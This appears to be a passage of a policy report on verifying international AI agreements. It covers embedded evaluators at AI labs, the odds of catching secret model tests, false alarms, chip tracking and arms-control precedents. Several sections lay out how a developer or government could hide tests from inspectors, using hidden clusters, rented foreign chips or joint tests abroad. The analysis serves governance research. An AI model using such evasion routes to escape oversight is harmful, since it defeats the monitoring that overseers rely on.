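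Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

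The rules on talking to staff matter most for finding secret tests. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a hidden test would therefore lose anonymity before describing it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention such a test.

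Employees may already be nervous about talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an agreement that relied on informants would need a law stating which disclosures to evaluators an employer may not punish.

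METR's team at Anthropic would have the best chance of noticing a test abroad. If Anthropic's staff commissioned one, the company's systems might contain a contract, a transfer of weights or a discussion of the results, and a colleague might mention it. Transluce will be able to read many transcripts of OpenAI's past training and evaluation runs, and Anthropic found its own incidents from April in records of this kind. But OpenAI selects much of what Transluce sees, and Transluce's published terms don't give it access to the computers of a foreign subsidiary or an outside tester.

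The evaluators mostly assess how models behave and whether the safeguards work. None is assigned to look for undeclared tests, since no agreement requires anyone to declare tests. To serve as inspectors, they would need a complete list of the developer's evaluation contracts, foreign subsidiaries and copies of model weights, and the right to report directly to the agreement's inspectorate.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This would make it harder to compare developers. Inspectors following an evaluator or a cloud provider with several clients would want to work across labs at once. A shared inspectorate could combine the reports from each lab without letting the embedded teams see each other's material,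 but the labs would have to trust it with all the reports.

The pledges also cover only companies that chose to make them. If a government asked a developer to help with a secret military test, the government could keep the embedded evaluators out of the project on grounds of national security. If it instead ran the test in its own laboratory with a copy of the weights, the evaluators might see only the transfer of the weights.

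## How much undetected testing an agreement can tolerate

Inspectors with a 5 per cent chance of catching each secret test will miss nearly all of them, so the parties have to decide beforehand how much cheating they can tolerate. In a Cold War study of arms control, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that total certainty was unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

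Verification is adequate if a party can detect the violations that matter early enough to respond. American officials used the term "adequate" verification in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration preferred "effective", which it meant to be stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. A treaty might meet that standard even if a few extra missiles went unnoticed.

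Somebody still has to decide which violations matter. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a conservative critique of Cold War arms control, rejected the assumption that Soviet violations were irrelevant because the secret gains were small. It cited the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile, as an example of a serious violation. Judging which violations matter is even harder with AI, because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

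The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, published three questions to ask about any treaty. Can the monitors overcome a cheater's efforts to hide? Is the verification good enough, given the other side's record and the harm a violation would do? Could remedies reverse the damage in time? A ban on dangerous tests does worst on the last question.

### What each duty can tolerate

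A compute cap can tolerate a lot of secret testing. The billion-token test on 16 H100s takes about 280 chip-hours, while training a model up to the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A party could run a hundred such tests on hidden chips and use only a tenth of the computing needed to train one model to that ceiling.

A large hidden stock of chips is much more serious, though how serious depends on the cap. Suppose a party hides 20,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the world's AI chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, the chips would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, but would need about 19 months to reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Miotti and colleagues propose. Inspectors who found the site after six months would be far too late to prevent a breach of the lower cap, but in good time to prevent a breach of the higher one. The higher cap is easier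 to verify because it allows much larger training runs.

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect system covers 80 per cent of a rival's hardware. They leave the answer to politics, but part of it can be calculated. A fifth of the world's chips is about 4 million, and if one party could link them all, they would reach even 10^27 FLOP in about three days.

When an agreement requires developers to submit models for testing, the damage from secret rehearsals depends on the official test. If the evaluators use hidden questions and try to draw out abilities with further training, rehearsals help developers less and the agreement can tolerate more of them. A regulator that learns of the rehearsals before release can also test the model again, but after release it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

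A single violation can defeat a ban on a particular test, and inspectors might have only 17.5 hours to prevent it. Late detection still has some value if the victim can defend itself. A state that learns of a working attack on its power grid may have time to repair the weakness, but developing a vaccine against a new pathogen would take much longer. So a ban on pathogen tests probably can't meet the standard of adequate verification, and states that want one anyway would rely mainly on deterrence. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

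Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Suppose successful cheating is worth 1 to a state, and the penalty for getting caught is *L* in the same units. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of stopping a secret training run before it finishes, *L* has to be above 1 to deter it. With the same chance of detecting a forbidden test, *L* has to be above 2, because the state keeps what it learned even if it is caught. If the chance of detection is only 5 per cent, *L* has to be above 19 for the training run and above 20 for the test. The members seem unlikely to impose a penalty that large on the United States or China.

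### When layers add up

Suppose an agreement has three independent ways of catching a secret test. Informants have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, a chip registry 40 per cent and traffic records 30 per cent. The cheater's chance of escaping all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the inspectors have a 79 per cent chance of catching the test. Harack and colleagues give a similar example, in which a cheater has a 20 per cent chance of evading one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, and therefore a 1 per cent chance of evading both. They add that the calculation holds only if the mechanisms are fully independent.

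The three detection methods often won't be independent when tests are secret. A developer that puts 16 smuggled chips and five loyal engineers in a rented office avoids the registry and the traffic records with one decision, and leaves very few people who could inform. If every secret test that escapes the informants also escapes the other two methods, those methods add nothing and the combined chance of detection stays close to 50 per cent. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If a third of cheaters can hide from all three methods, and the methods work independently against the rest, the overall chance is about 53 per cent.

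Negotiators should therefore choose verification layers that fail for different reasons. A second hotline for informants adds little if only the same five engineers know about the secret testing. A record of model weights leaving a monitored facility adds more, because a developer with smuggled chips would still have to explain a missing copy. But extra layers expose more information, and Harack and colleagues warn that a combination may threaten a state's secrets more than any single mechanism would.

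Multiplying the chances of escape also makes sense only for layers that cover the same route. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a test inside a monitored facility and a 5 per cent chance of catching one at a hidden cluster, a sensible cheater uses the hidden cluster, and better equipment in the facility won't help. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a verification system as about as strong as its weakest part. They note that a cheater might split a large violation into small ones along several routes, but a secret test is already small enough not to need splitting.

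### What false alarms cost

Inspectors could catch more cheaters by investigating every faint suspicion, but most of the suspects would be innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. A screening method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites would produce 100 to 300 false alarms. If one site is hiding something, and the method has a 79 per cent chance of flagging it, each flagged site has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the guilty one.

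At the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed each side, visiting 100 flagged sites would take more than five years. A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to between one and three. But if that check also had a 79 per cent chance of flagging the violating site, both checks would flag it only 62 per cent of the time.

A small test is even harder to find with this kind of screening, because the cluster of 16 H100s draws too little power to be on the list of candidates. If inspectors extended the list to a million ordinary commercial buildings, a 1 per cent error rate would give them 10,000 false alarms.

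Inspectors will often be unable to prove or rule out a violation after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow up an ambiguous finding by sampling more of the suspect's records and interviewing more of its staff. This also gives honest operators a reason to keep good records, since sloppy records would lead to more inspections. At $3 per chip-hour, pausing a site with 100,000 H100s during the investigation would lose its operator $7.2 million a day, so a party could use accusations to harm a competitor.

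The parties also have to agree on who judges the evidence. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, lists who decides whether an activity is illegal among the fundamental questions in verification. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study that recommended a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguities promptly. Such a commission can clear up honest mistakes, but it can't make a government admit to a secret test. The United States and the Soviet Union had one, but the Heritage Foundation denied that it had done much to promote compliance.

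### Three designs against three secret tests

The table applies three designs to the hidden cluster, the rented chips and the joint test described earlier. Each case assumes one test on 16 H100s, using a model trained in the developer's home state after the agreement began. For the rented chips and the joint test, the host state is not a party to the agreement. Two member governments ordered the joint test, and a company is responsible for the tests on the hidden cluster and the rented chips.

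The ratings are analysis, not measurement. Nobody has operated any of these designs, and a reasonable person could move several entries by a step.

| Secret test | Declarations only | Declarations and monitored facilities | Both, plus chip tracking, duties on nationals and challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster at home | Very poor: the developer files the only report | Poor: the records don't cover the cluster, but may show a copy of the weights leaving | Fair if the chips are registered, poor if they come from untracked stock; a tip could lead to an inspection |
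| Chips rented abroad | Very poor: the provider has no duty to report | Poor: the copy of the weights may be the only trace | Poor to fair: the chips are where the registry places them, but inspectors could look for the contract at the developer's offices |
| Joint test in a third state | Very poor: both governments leave it out | Very poor: both governments can invent a reason for the transfer of weights | Poor: neither government will prosecute, but more people know and some have to travel |

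Monitored facilities improve the first two cases only by controlling how models leave. If anyone could already download the model, the middle column would be no better than the first.

Of the additions in the last column, chip tracking and, if someone has provided a lead, challenge inspections matter most for the hidden cluster. Duties on nationals matter most for the staff who travel to the joint test. Customer checks by cloud providers would probably help more with the rented chips than anything in the table.

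The ratings would be much higher for a large training run, which is harder to hide and harder to supply with untracked chips. The full design could therefore be adequate for a fairly loose compute cap but inadequate for a ban on a single test, even if the inspectors did equally good work on both.

### The dispute over feasibility

Harack and colleagues think states could verify many AI agreements. Some are feasible today, such as pooling resources for a shared project, because a joint institution gives its members plenty of information. States could verify others, such as rules on data-centre computing, after five years of serious effort. The team deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that states will want to regulate even secret uses of AI. They are still optimistic because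 chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and surround with monitoring equipment. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after the five years.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large-scale computing. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but say a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They argue that leaving out small-scale uses could be an advantage, because inspectors would not have to intrude on ordinary computer owners, but admit that a powerful model might be dangerous even if it runs on only a few chips.

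Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about every part of verification except finding hidden chips. They think inspectors could control monitored facilities, since in the worst case an operator can cut the power, and could track new chips, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the required lithography machines. But if inspectors can't find hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten write, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

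These researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues mainly ask whether states could verify rules on data centres and large computing projects. Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. A secret test already needs relatively little computing, so the optimistic findings about data centres give little reason to expect that it would be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten don't recommend putting all research into the search for hidden chips, since progress may be easier on the other two problems.

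Other writers doubt that states will accept the access this requires. Most of them wrote about nuclear weapons, but their reasons also apply here. The Foreign Service Journal points out that the inspected party is a sovereign nation that must agree to every element of an inspection, and that a visit shows only one place at one time. SIPRI's *Verification* argued in the 1980s that on-site inspection had serious political and technical limitations, and that many people in the West overestimated its usefulness. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this subject, but acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may defeat an agreement before technical ones do.

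### How fast computing needs fall

The researchers' disagreement depends partly on how long a given compute threshold remains useful. Today, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to train a model at the 10^24 FLOP limit. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 80 days two years from now.

New hardware makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Combined with better algorithms, this would cut the power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 23 in two years, so a training run that needs a 10 MW site now would need about 430 kW. But if inspectors tracked every chip made after the agreement began, a cheater would have to use old chips and would benefit only from the better algorithms.

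Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a specific capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while states prepare defences. Anyone who expects those defences within a few years can accept a verification system that gradually becomes less effective.

### How many chips are already untracked

Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 chips each. The number of untraced chips might fall quickly once inspectors compared the parties' declarations with manufacturers' sales records.

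How many chips inspectors can miss depends on whether the agreement caps compute or bans tests. If they accounted for 99.9 per cent of the world's chips, about 20,000 would be missing, which might be tolerable under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. But those chips would still make 1,250 clusters of 16. To rule out even one such cluster under a ban on tests, inspectors would have to account for all but 15 of the world's chips, and even that would not be enough for a model that fits on one chip. No chip count will be that accurate, so better counts could settle much of the argument about compute caps but would barely affect the one about tests.

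### How much intrusion states accept

Governments sometimes come to accept monitoring they once rejected. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union at first condemned American photographic satellites as a violation of international law, then dropped its objection in 1963, most likely because Soviet leaders realised they would benefit from satellites as much as the Americans would. The United States also avoided embarrassing them, and no president publicly admitted to photographing Soviet territory until 1978.

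Missile telemetry, the data that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, caused much more trouble. American monitors needed it to check treaty limits on missiles, but it also helped them estimate the missiles' accuracy, which no treaty limited. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how much the Americans could intercept and began encrypting the data. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and the two sides argued about when it did.

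AI evaluation records are more like telemetry than satellite photographs. A log that shows whether a developer ran a forbidden test also shows how good its model is, and the developer can encrypt or delete it. An agreement that let companies withhold secrets "except where this impedes verification" would lead to the same argument.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, describes the current challenges facing nuclear arms control as unprecedented. Even a government that wants an agreement may not be able to persuade its legislature. Corden recounts that the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 after senators questioned whether it was effectively verifiable and what undetected cheating might do.

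A narrow agreement has better prospects. Harack and colleagues note that the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, achieved fairly high certainty through years of detailed negotiation and a tight focus on one activity. States will probably let rivals count their chips long before they let them read their test logs. A chip count would provide most of the evidence needed to verify a compute cap, but verifying a ban on tests would require the logs.
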